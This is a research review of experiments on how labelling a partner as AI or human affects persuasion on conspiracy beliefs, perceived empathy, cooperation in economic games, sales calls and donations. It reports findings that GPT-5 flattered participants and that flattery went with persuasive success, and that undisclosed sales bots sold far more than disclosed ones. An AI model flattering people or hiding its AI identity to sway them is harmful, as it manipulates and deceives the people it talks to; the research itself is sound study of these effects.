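Both teams adapted an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found in 2024 that debating with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Boissin and colleagues let participants choose the topic. In their final sample, 506 people discussed a conspiracy theory, and 449 who reported no conspiracy theory discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Confidence in these beliefs fell by about 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second. In some conversations, the researchers also told the model to write more like a person. Neither the label nor the tone had a significant effect on either kind of belief.

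Ballot and colleagues recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes towards the Covid-19 vaccine, and had them debate a Covid-19 conspiracy theory with a language model labelled as either an AI or a human. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by 12.9 under the human label, a difference of 5.88 points (95 per cent interval 2.58 to 9.17; *d* = 0.30). In a control group that talked to the model about their experiences with the fire department, confidence in the theory rose by 0.8 points.

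| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic** | Any conspiracy theory, or another belief that experts reject | Conspiracy theories about Covid-19 |
| **People analysed** | 955 | 554, about a third of them in the control group |
| **Language model** | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Length of debate** | Two rounds | Three rounds |
| **Supposed human** | An "expert" | A communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker |
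| **People who doubted the human label** | Included in the main analysis | Excluded |
| **Effect of the label** | None detected | Human label more persuasive by 5.88 points |

Ballot and colleagues also counted the people who ended below the midpoint of the scale, and so no longer leaned towards believing the theory. They made up 18 per cent of people under the human label and 12 per cent under the AI label, and the difference was not significant. But in this count, someone whose confidence falls from 95 to 55 is the same as someone whose confidence does not change, so the lack of a significant difference is only a weak reason to doubt the main result.

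Chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Boissin and colleagues had roughly 478 people under each label. If changes in confidence varied as much in their experiment as in Ballot and colleagues' AI-label group, where the standard deviation was about 17 points, the standard error of the difference between their labels would be:

17 × √(1/478 + 1/478) ≈ 1.1 points

Boissin and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a true difference of 5.88 points, which is more than five times this error. Every *p* value involving the label was above 0.25, so their estimate was within about 1.3 points of zero, and a true difference of more than about 3.4 points is unlikely. Ballot and colleagues' interval starts at 2.58. An advantage of about 3 points for the human label would therefore be just compatible with both experiments, only if the two results differed from it by chance in opposite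 directions.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model that leaves out six terms: the label, the tone and four interactions. If each term contributed equally, the Bayes factor for leaving out the label alone would be the sixth root of 518,000, or about 9, which is moderate evidence that the label made no difference.

### Who believed the human label

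The experiment by Boissin and colleagues may have missed an effect because the word "expert" is vague. Of the participants in the expert group who wrote enough to classify, about two-thirds (45 out of every 66) described their partner as human. If believing this adds 5.88 points and two-thirds of the group believed it, the group's average would rise by about 4 points, which the experiment would probably have detected. If only 45 per cent believed it, the average would rise by 2.6 points, which the experiment could have missed.

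However, the researchers found no significant effect of the label when they excluded the people who suspected an AI. People who described a human partner also did not change their minds significantly more than those who described an AI. These comparisons rely on what people wrote after the conversation, so Boissin and colleagues caution against reading them as cause and effect. The label "expert" also implied that the partner was knowledgeable as well as human, which should have given it an extra advantage over the AI label, but no such advantage appeared.

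The higher dropout in the expert group is a much less likely explanation. Out of every 100 people who started, about 57 finished in the AI group and 52 or 53 in the expert group, so roughly five more left the expert group. Suppose that these five would otherwise have finished, and that their absence hid a true advantage of 5.88 points for the expert label. They would have had to change their minds by about 70 points more than everyone else:

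5.88 × 57.3 / 4.8 ≈ 70

The people who left were also probably harder to persuade than average. If so, their absence would have made the expert label look more effective than it was.

Ballot and colleagues' exclusion of 87 doubters from the human-label group is harder to dismiss. Their reported statistics imply that 182 people remained, so they removed almost a third of the group. Many participants had reason to be suspicious, because the researchers recruited only people who had used chatbots before and had agreed to take part in deception studies. For ethical reasons, the researchers also instructed the model to admit that it was an AI if anyone asked. Participants who thought to ask could therefore learn the truth and be excluded for doubting, leaving less inquisitive people in the group.

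How much this matters depends on how the excluded people responded to the debate. The table below adds them back to the human-label group under four assumptions.

| Assumed change among the 87 doubters | Average fall for everyone given the human label | Advantage over the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 12.9 points, like the people who remained | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Fell by 7.1 points, like the AI-label group | 11.0 | 4.0 |
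| Did not change | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Rose by 5.2 points | 7.1 | 0 |

The exclusions could explain the whole difference only if the doubters had become more confident in the conspiracy theory, which is possible but unusual. If they had not changed their minds at all, the remaining advantage would be 1.7 points, which is about one standard error and not significant. It seems most natural to assume that people who saw through the human label changed their minds as much as people who received the AI label, because both groups thought they were dealing with an AI. That leaves an advantage of about 4 points, which is large enough to matter but closer to the range consistent with Boissin and colleagues' data.

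The vague label and the exclusions could together reconcile the experiments, though neither fully does so alone. Suppose that believing the partner is human adds 4 points. The expert group in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of whom believed this, would gain 2.7 points, which is within the range the data permit. Ballot and colleagues would find a gain of 4 points plus whatever they added by excluding people who were hard to persuade.

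### Health, timing and trust in AI

Ballot and colleagues prefer to explain the disagreement by the date and the personal importance of health. Like Boissin and colleagues, Costello and colleagues recruited one sample by letting people choose a theory. The most common topic in that sample was the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963, and only 8 per cent of the theories concerned health. Someone who refused a vaccine because of a conspiracy theory has more reason to care who tells them they were wrong.

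Some evidence shows that people rate medical advice less highly when they think an AI wrote it. The first experiment in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* divided 1,050 people into three groups, which saw advice attributed to a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. People rated advice labelled as human more empathic (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28) than advice labelled as AI. They rated advice attributed to a human working with an AI no higher than advice attributed to an AI alone. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

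These effects are about as large as the one Ballot and colleagues found, but they do not show that the label has a different effect on health topics. In *Label Over Logic?*, a study of flawed arguments, people also trusted human-labelled comments more than AI-labelled ones, and being familiar with AI did not protect them from this bias. Both studies measured ratings, so neither shows that the label would have changed what people believed about their health. A direct test would assign the same participants to debate either a vaccine theory or the Kennedy assassination, and compare the effect of the label on the two topics.

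It is even harder to test the timing explanation, that people had become warier of AI by the time Ballot and colleagues collected their data. In the pooled results in *Descriptive Statistics*, AI sources had a smaller disadvantage in studies since 2020 than in those from the 2010s, which counts against a simple decline in trust. But that comparison is too coarse to detect a change between two experiments run within a few years of each other.

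Wariness could also come from the participants rather than the date. People who distrust a vaccine may also distrust the companies that build chatbots, and may find a student or a trainee social worker less threatening. Ballot and colleagues name the topic and the date as the two differences between the experiments, but the experiments also differed in the language model, the number of rounds, the source of participants and the description of the human. With at least six differences between two experiments, we cannot tell which mattered.

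### What perceived neutrality can explain

Ballot and colleagues' best evidence for a mechanism is that perceived neutrality seemed to account for much of the human label's advantage. They estimated this with a *mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. People given the human label rated their partner 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of neutrality went with a further fall of 5.65 points in confidence, after the researchers accounted for the label and for how threatened people felt. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that seems to pass through neutrality:

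0.68 × 5.65 ≈ 3.8 points

This is about two-thirds of the human label's advantage. But the researchers asked about neutrality after the debate, when people had already changed their minds or refused to. One question was whether the partner's position was "rooted in an objective analysis of the issue". A person who has just accepted an argument will probably agree, and a person who has rejected it will probably not, even if neither thought about neutrality during the debate. The calculation would give the same result if being persuaded had led people to rate their partner as neutral, rather than the reverse.

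The exclusions may have affected these ratings too. Participants who realised that the researchers had deceived them probably rated their partner as less neutral, and Ballot and colleagues removed them only from the human-label group. Removing them would raise the average neutrality rating of the supposed humans even if the label had no effect on anyone's judgement.

If neutrality came from the invented occupations, a journalist might seem less neutral than a trainee social worker and persuade fewer vaccine sceptics. But Ballot and colleagues found that the human label worked about equally well with all three occupations. However, each story had only about 60 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, or 10 points.

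Another possible explanation is that the replies were too blunt for what people expected of an AI. Ballot and colleagues doubt this, because Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like tone made no significant difference under either label. In the AI-label group, how far people thought the AI acted intentionally was almost completely unrelated to how much they changed their minds, so seeing the AI as more intentional did not seem to make it more persuasive.

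A better test would ask people, before the debate begins, how neutral they expect their partner to be. Researchers could also give two groups the same human label but tell one group that their partner works for a vaccine manufacturer. If neutrality is what matters, that partner should influence people less than a neutral person would, and perhaps less than a neutral AI would.

### Human or expert

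The word "human" covers both a professor and a stranger on the internet, and that difference may affect people more than the difference between human and machine. *Artificial Influence?*, a preprint by Natasha Goel and colleagues, therefore used a separate label for each kind of human. In the study, 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, others that they were talking to an expert on the topic, and the rest that they were talking to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

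Participants became less certain of their beliefs under all three labels, and 29 per cent switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did. The fellow-respondent and ChatGPT labels did not differ significantly, so calling the model human was not enough to give it a detectable advantage over calling it ChatGPT. An ordinary respondent may seem more relatable than ChatGPT but less knowledgeable, and these impressions could cancel out.

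The researchers conclude that human experts have a much stronger appeal than AI, but the results in the abstract do not establish this. Even if only the expert label differs significantly from the fellow-respondent label, the expert and ChatGPT labels may not differ significantly from each other. Suppose the expert label adds 3 points to the effect of the fellow-respondent label, the ChatGPT label adds 2, and a difference must reach 2.5 points to be significant. Only the expert label's increase is significant, but it is just 1 point larger than the ChatGPT label's, and that difference is not significant. A direct comparison of the expert and ChatGPT labels would test whether the expert label has a stronger effect.

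Ballot and colleagues' supposed humans were mostly students or trainees, yet they influenced participants more than the supposed AI did, while the fellow respondent in *Artificial Influence?* did not. *Artificial Influence?* presented the respondent as someone who disagreed with the participant, which invites an argument, whereas Ballot and colleagues gave their supposed humans a reason to take part, such as learning how to discuss complicated topics. People may listen more readily to someone practising a skill than to someone who has come to contradict them.

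*Artificial Influence?* also weakened the case that perceived neutrality makes AI more persuasive. People who thought AI was more objective or knowledgeable did not respond detectably better to the ChatGPT label. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), Goel concluded that the persuasion had little to do with ChatGPT's identity. She also reported that the conversations did not shift Republican participants' beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. On those topics, there was little persuasion for a label to increase.

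### Labelled messages

An AI label might matter less on a fixed message than in a conversation, because a reader does not have to concede a point to anyone. Gallegos and colleagues found that the label did not significantly affect support for four policies: research into geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for content. They chose these policies because few people hold firm views on them, which should have made support easier for both the messages and the labels to change.

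The AI label also made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points in favour of the AI label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96). The labels did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. In the published version, the researchers corrected the number of people excluded for doubting the human label from 74 to 57, but their estimates stayed the same.

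Both labels described the author as an expert, so apparent expertise differed less between them than in the experiments by Boissin and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of human against machine, but calling the AI an expert may have made it sound unusually impressive. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a plainer or more sceptical AI label might reduce persuasion. People may also give more credit to expertise in a human than in a machine.

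Older participants, however, reacted an estimated 3.13 points worse to the AI label than to the human label (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 5.80). The researchers tested five characteristics, including education and political party, and found an effect only for age. They adjusted for the number of tests, but the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.044), so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a label could have no detectable effect in the population as a whole and still matter for health messages aimed at older people.

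Labelling a misleading message as AI-written does not seem to stop it from influencing people. The two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* had 1,223 participants. A misleading article written by an AI influenced their reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

Research from before 2025 had more mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another experiment, learning that an AI had written some advice made people think its source was less competent, but did not change how good they thought the advice was or whether they intended to use it. In a third, people liked vaccine messages attributed to AI less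 than similar messages attributed to authorities such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but this comparison does not separate a preference for humans from respect for a public institution.

Asking people to judge an argument encourages them to use the label, because it is one of the few things they know about the source. Asking their opinion of the policy before and after they read the argument, as Gallegos and colleagues did, gives them less reason to think about the author. This may explain why AI labels affect ratings more reliably than they affect opinions.

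Gallegos and colleagues suggest another reason for their result. Their message relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers may find credible whoever wrote it. They expect an AI label to weaken a message more when it depends on personal stories or human-sounding appeals. The same could be true of conversations that offer sympathy instead of facts.

### What participants guess for themselves

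Some researchers do not label the partner, but ask participants afterwards whether they thought it was a human or an AI. Their guesses depend on what the partner wrote, which also affects how persuasive it was. Comparing people who guessed "human" with people who guessed "AI" is therefore not equivalent to comparing groups that the researchers assigned to those beliefs.

Suppose 100 people talk to human advisors, and believing that an advisor is human or an AI has no effect on persuasion. Half of them receive long, confident explanations, which persuade 80 per cent of them and lead 80 per cent to suspect an AI. The other half receive short messages, which persuade 40 per cent and lead 20 per cent to suspect an AI. Of the 50 people who guess "AI", 36 are persuaded (72 per cent), compared with 24 of the 50 who guess "human" (48 per cent). A researcher who compared these two groups would find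 a gap of 24 percentage points, even though belief had no effect.

The influence may also come before the belief. After changing their mind, a person may decide that only a machine could have known so much, or that only a human could have been so understanding. Randomly assigning the labels avoids both problems.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of how little can be learned from guesses. In its fourth experiment, participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who argued for a particular answer. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers called both only "advisor". Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

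GPT-5 secured agreement 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisors. This comparison varied who actually gave the advice, with no label to change what people believed about the source. GPT-5's typical message was about four times as long as a person's, and it used mathematics in 59 per cent of its conversations, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Earlier research, including Salvi and colleagues (2025), had also found that language models could match or outperform people in single attempts at persuasion.

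Afterwards, 94 per cent of the people who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI. Only nine thought it was human. Eight of these nine (89 per cent) had accepted its answer in the last discussion, compared with 69 per cent of those who recognised the AI. The difference was not significant, and with so few people, the true rate among those who think it is human could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to almost 100 per cent. Of the people who had talked to a human, 53 per cent thought they had talked to an AI, so they did no better than chance. Their guesses made no significant difference to persuasion either (51 against 47 per cent).

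In this experiment, recognising an AI did not prevent it from persuading people more often than human advisors did. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5 would have done even better if people had believed it was human. GPT-5's style helps to explain why people's guesses about whether an advisor was an AI could mislead. It flattered people more often than human advisors did, and across the four experiments, flattery from a language model was associated with greater success, so flattery may both reveal a chatbot and help it to persuade.

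An advisor's past accuracy mattered more than whether people guessed it was a human or an AI. GPT-5 won the last discussion 90 per cent of the time if it had been right in the previous four, but 55 per cent if it had been right in only two of them. A good record hardly helped human advisors (51 against 45 per cent). The more likely reason seems to be that human advisors could not always explain the correct answers they were assigned. Jones and colleagues suggest another reason, that people may expect machines to behave more consistently and so give more weight to their past accuracy. But about half of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI, so they should have given it credit for its record too.

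In an earlier experiment, where participants never learned the right answers, Jones and colleagues found that an AI assistant with a record of always being wrong still persuaded 48 per cent of people to abandon a correct answer they had been confident of. An assistant with a perfect record persuaded 38 per cent, which was not a significant difference. When participants did learn the right answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 21 per cent and the one with a perfect record persuaded 67 per cent. Learning that a source has been wrong can clearly reduce its influence, but the evidence that an AI label does so is mixed.

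Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues and did research in advance. The AI and the experts used different words and arguments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what participants believed about their partners.

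### Comfort and empathy

An AI label should weaken comforting words more than factual arguments, as Gallegos and colleagues' explanation of their own result implies. An argument about vaccines can be correct whoever makes it, but "I'm so sorry, I know how much that hurts" is partly a claim about the speaker. Many people will think that claim is false if the speaker is a program that has never been hurt.

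Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the actual source of a message from the source people believed it had. Messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes what is evidently the same study, and adds that people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were accurately labeled.

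The effects of source and belief cancel out in this equality, because the better writing makes up for the label. That may be good news for people who use chatbots, but it also gives companies a reason to hide the label, since the AI's words would comfort people most if they thought a person had written them.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received a reply written by an AI. When they thought the reply came from a human, they rated it as more empathic and supportive, and they felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

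In the first of these studies, the researchers told participants that they had been paired with either an AI or another participant, and made everyone wait 60 seconds for the reply. The human label raised empathy ratings (*d* = 0.34). *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025), a class project, repeated the procedure with a newer language model and found a *d* of 0.47 in a final sample of 272 people, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The two estimates are compatible, so the larger one is not evidence that people have become warier of AI. The new participants were also much older (a median age of 46.5, compared with an average of 28.4 in the original study), and Gallegos and colleagues found that older people reacted more strongly to the AI label.

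Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing a person's feelings and caring about them. Similarly, Zhao found that the label made a significant difference to how much people thought the responder shared their feelings and cared about them, but not to how well they thought it understood them. People seem more willing to believe that an AI can understand a situation than that it cares.

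Among people told that a human wrote the reply, those who suspected the writer had used AI found it less empathic and supportive. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the label, because a formulaic reply could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating. Zhao found a tendency in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. She wondered whether people now find it more acceptable for others to use AI when writing to them, as long as the sender means what the message says.

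If the value of a reply depends on someone having cared enough to write it, people should prefer a human even when the AI writes better. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that they do, sometimes even when they have to wait longer for the human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that most earlier researchers assigned people to a source instead of letting them choose. An AI that comforts people well in an experiment may help fewer people in practice if many would not choose to confide in it.

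These ratings are strictly judgements of the reply, like the credibility ratings that often fail to predict persuasion. But feeling heard is much of what people want from emotional support, so these ratings are closer to the outcome that matters. Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label changed people's emotions supports this, at least for the moments just after they read the reply.

Longer conversations may help people in ways that depend less on the label. In an experiment described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people disclosed their feelings over a 25-minute conversation and gained emotional, psychological and relational benefits whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. Putting a problem into words may help by itself, whereas a short reply can help only through what it says and who seems to have written it.

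## Cooperation, sales and donations

Researchers have studied whether people treat a partner differently if they think it is an AI, using economic games in which participants keep what they earn and real requests to buy something or give to charity. Treating a partner differently in these settings can cost one side or both money, whereas rating a reply as less empathic because an AI wrote it costs nothing.

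### Caring about the other player

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. In the *dictator game*, one player divides the sum and the other has no say.

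In the dictator game, a selfish player keeps all the money. People who give some away care about the other player or want to seem fair, and both reasons weaken when the other player is a program that has no use for money. An argument about a vaccine is different because the speaker loses no money if the listener rejects it. Believing that a partner is human could therefore change how much people share without changing how easily they are persuaded. This fits the pooled results of Zhou and colleagues, in which people showed much less prosocial behaviour towards machines than towards humans but made almost the same strategic choices with both in economic games.

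The prisoner's dilemma can show how concern for a partner changes a decision. In the version that Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used, each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the cooperator nothing. Take a player who is sure that the partner will cooperate, and who values each of the partner's points at a fraction *w* of one of their own:

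Value of cooperating = 30 + 30*w*

Value of defecting = 37 + 0*w*

Cooperating is better if *w*, the value a player places on the other's points, is more than 7/30, or about 0.23. A player who values another person's points at 0.3 and a program's at 0 will cooperate with the person and exploit the program, even though they expect both to cooperate.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2021. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, people cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one and felt less guilty about exploiting it, even though they expected both to be equally cooperative. Distrust of the AI therefore does not explain why they cooperated with it less.

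Whether people cooperate less with a machine than with a human depends on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compares 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans. Each played one round of either the prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, in which relying on the other player helps only if that player does not take advantage. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, but the Japanese cooperated equally with both. A machine has no stake in the game in either country, so this cannot be the whole explanation, and people's attitudes to machines must matter too. However, the American data came from the earlier research on exploiting AI, so the two samples may differ in date as well as country.

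### When a cooperative partner admits to being a bot

In games that last many rounds, a partner's skill matters as well as its label. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied the two separately in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told about half of them the truth about which it was. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, cautiously forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

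| | Told that the partner is human | Told that the partner is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is human** | 170 players | 180 players |
| **Partner is a bot** | 160 players | 188 players |

Players cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined during the game while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But players cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was.

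People therefore cooperated more with a bot that passed as human than with a real human. They cooperated less with a bot identified as a bot than with a human until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level. Comparing only the two groups that were told the truth about their partners would have hidden the bot's skill at sustaining cooperation.

The label made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round, before either player had seen the other move. In the second round, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a supposed human, after the researchers accounted for the partner's first move. If half of the players cooperated with a supposed bot, about 62 per cent would cooperate with a supposed human. People may be willing to cooperate with a machine at first but feel less obliged to reciprocate, although the first-round estimate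 is too imprecise to establish this. It is compatible with an effect almost as large as the one in the second round.

Some of the later difference probably came from the bot's behaviour. The bot adjusted its expected payoff to its results, and a lower expected payoff made it do less to establish mutual cooperation. People defected more against bots labelled as bots, so those bots lowered their expected payoffs further than bots that passed as human. The label started a cycle in which each side gave the other less reason to cooperate. Such cycles also occur outside the laboratory, but this one made the difference over 50 rounds larger than the direct effect of belief on any one decision.

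Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to remove the penalty by telling another 190 players, who knew their partner was a bot, that people do better when they treat the bot like a human. The advice made essentially no difference, although it was good advice, since players who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more. But one sentence of advice before a long game is a weak test of whether people can learn to cooperate with machines.

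The researchers checked only whether players could recall what they had been told about their partner, not whether they believed it. They collected the data in late 2017 and early 2018, when players had less reason than they would now to suspect that a partner described as human was a machine.

### Language models as partners

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people played five games, including the ultimatum and trust games, with a human or with a language model that took a person's place. The model made the decision either because the person had delegated it or because of a random draw. In all five games, people made choices that lowered payoffs more often when they faced the AI than when they faced a human.

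This result complicates the explanation based on concern for the partner. The AI was standing in for a person who presumably still received the money, so someone who cared about that person should have been just as generous. Perhaps people forget about the person behind a machine. They may also have expected the AI to play differently, which would change the best move even for a selfish player. Resentment towards a person who delegates is a less likely explanation, because the researchers pooled cases where the person chose to delegate with cases where delegation was decided at random.

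Conversation may make up for some of this reluctance. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Players knew when their partner was an AI. Those paired with the AI cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds if they could not chat with it, 84 per cent if they could chat once before each game, and 85 per cent if they could chat before every round. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI as often. That difference was only marginally significant, and it was undetectable in the last three of the seven games.

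Repeated play gives people a reason to cooperate with a language model even if they don't care how many points it earns. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance that the game would continue, so it lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 5 × 30 = 150 points each. A player who defects in the first round, and whose partner then defects for the rest of the game, earns about 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if the partner is willing to cooperate and will retaliate against defection, and a short chat can establish both.

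But talking may also help when retaliation is impossible. Anwar and Georgalos cite research by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication increased cooperation with language models in single-round games. People may feel bound by what they have said, even to a machine, though Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a human. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, players almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

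The GPT-5.2 experiment does not isolate the effect of belief, because the human and AI partners also behaved differently. GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so players may have cooperated with it because it was reliable. The experiment also had no group that played silently against humans, so it cannot show that chatting removed a penalty. Researchers could address both problems by telling some players that GPT-5.2 was a person and adding pairs of humans who play silently.

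Players seemed to approach the two partners differently. The most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move, while the most common with the AI was to cooperate whatever the partner did. An estimated 40 per cent of players used this second strategy with the AI, against 15 per cent with a human. These estimates are uncertain because partners so rarely defected, and the two strategies lead to the same moves when the partner never defects.

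Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested the effect of the label alone in a game for groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among all four. Three players were people, and the fourth was a simple program labelled either human or AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's previous average.

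The label did not significantly affect how much the 236 participants contributed. An equivalence test indicated that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, though the researchers had not chosen this limit before collecting the data. Nearly a fifth of the participants said they had doubted the description of their group at some point, but excluding them did not change the conclusion. The three people in each group influenced one another, so the experiment had fewer independent observations than participants.

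Mutzner and colleagues think the label had little effect because players saw only the group's total contribution, and so could not tell what the AI had done. Another possible reason is that each contribution also benefited two other people, so a player who cared nothing for an AI could still contribute to help them. Each token a player contributed returned 0.375 of a token to every member of the group. The contributor had a net loss of 0.625 of a token, while the other two people gained 0.75 between them and the labelled player gained 0.375. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the number of AI players while still showing only the total.

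In larger networks, a label can matter because people copy their neighbours. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that a few undercover bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation among people, especially if the bots are spread widely across the network. Groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. But hidden bots did not always help, and one openly identified bot did help by suggesting that players connect with cooperators and drop defectors. Players did not need to care what happened to that bot, because it gave them advice and did not ask them to sacrifice money for it.

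### Sales and dispatch calls

Customers can hang up on a caller they dislike, unlike participants in a laboratory game, who usually stay until the end. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a voice bot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The calls were highly structured, which limited the differences between callers.

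In sales calls, a bot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When, before the conversation, the bot disclosed that it was a bot, its purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 per cent, to below that of the inexperienced workers.

The gap between the undisclosed bot and the inexperienced workers came mainly from performance, assuming most customers took both for people. The bot had the same abilities whether or not it was disclosed, so the gap between those two kinds of call came from the disclosure. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

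Disclosure also made the calls much shorter, so customers heard less of the bot's pitch. Luo and colleagues report that their results hold when they account for customers who did not respond or hung up. Even so, customers who cut a call short may miss the offer that would have persuaded them. This may help explain why the AI label reduced influence so much more here than in the experiments on conspiracy theories, where nearly everyone in the analysis had completed the debate. A label may greatly reduce people's willingness to listen while having little effect on how persuasive they find an argument they do hear.

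Disclosing the bot's identity later reduced purchases less, which supports the explanation that sales fell mainly because customers stopped paying attention at the start. By the time of a late disclosure, customers have also begun to form an opinion of the offer, or even decided to buy, so they may still buy despite feeling deceived. The purchase rate does not measure that resentment.

In Fox School's *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), an article from his university, Luo said that sales could also fall by nearly 80 per cent if customers realised, without being told, that they were talking to a robot. The experiment does not show this, because it randomised only whether customers were told, and those who realise on their own are likely to be those for whom the bot performed worst.

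These voice bots date from 2019, and customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure. The effect may therefore have weakened since then as people became more familiar with AI. It could also have strengthened if people now associate automated calls with fraud. Only a new experiment with current voice models could show which change was larger.

A second field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Every call came from a bot, so the experiment compares only versions of the bot. Drivers were about 11 per cent less likely to respond if the bot identified itself as a bot at the beginning. They were also more likely to hang up, according to *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article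 from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler.

One experiment measured whether drivers responded to a call, and the other measured whether customers bought a financial product, which is a much larger commitment. A dispatcher also offers a driver paid work, while a salesperson wants the customer's money, so the driver has more reason to stay on the line whether the caller is a human or a machine, as persuasion knowledge theory would predict.

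Xu and colleagues also made the bot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. This increased responses by at least 5.6 per cent, the length of calls by 24.9 per cent and drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by 10.1 per cent. It helped even when the bot had identified itself as a bot, but it may not fully offset the effect of disclosure. If the effects on responses multiply, a human-sounding bot that identifies itself would get 0.89 × 1.056 ≈ 0.94 times as many responses as a plain bot that does not.

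The article appeared in 2026, but the journal received it in 2022, so the bot predates current voice models. Those models can sound much more human, even without added filler words, and listeners may find it harder to remember that the caller is a machine.

### Requests for donations

Charity appeals combine persuasion, as in sales, with a choice to give up money for someone else, as in economic games. When the charity helps children, the money goes to humans whether a person or a machine asks for it. If labelling a partner as a machine matters in economic games mainly because people do not care what a machine earns, the label should matter less in charity appeals.

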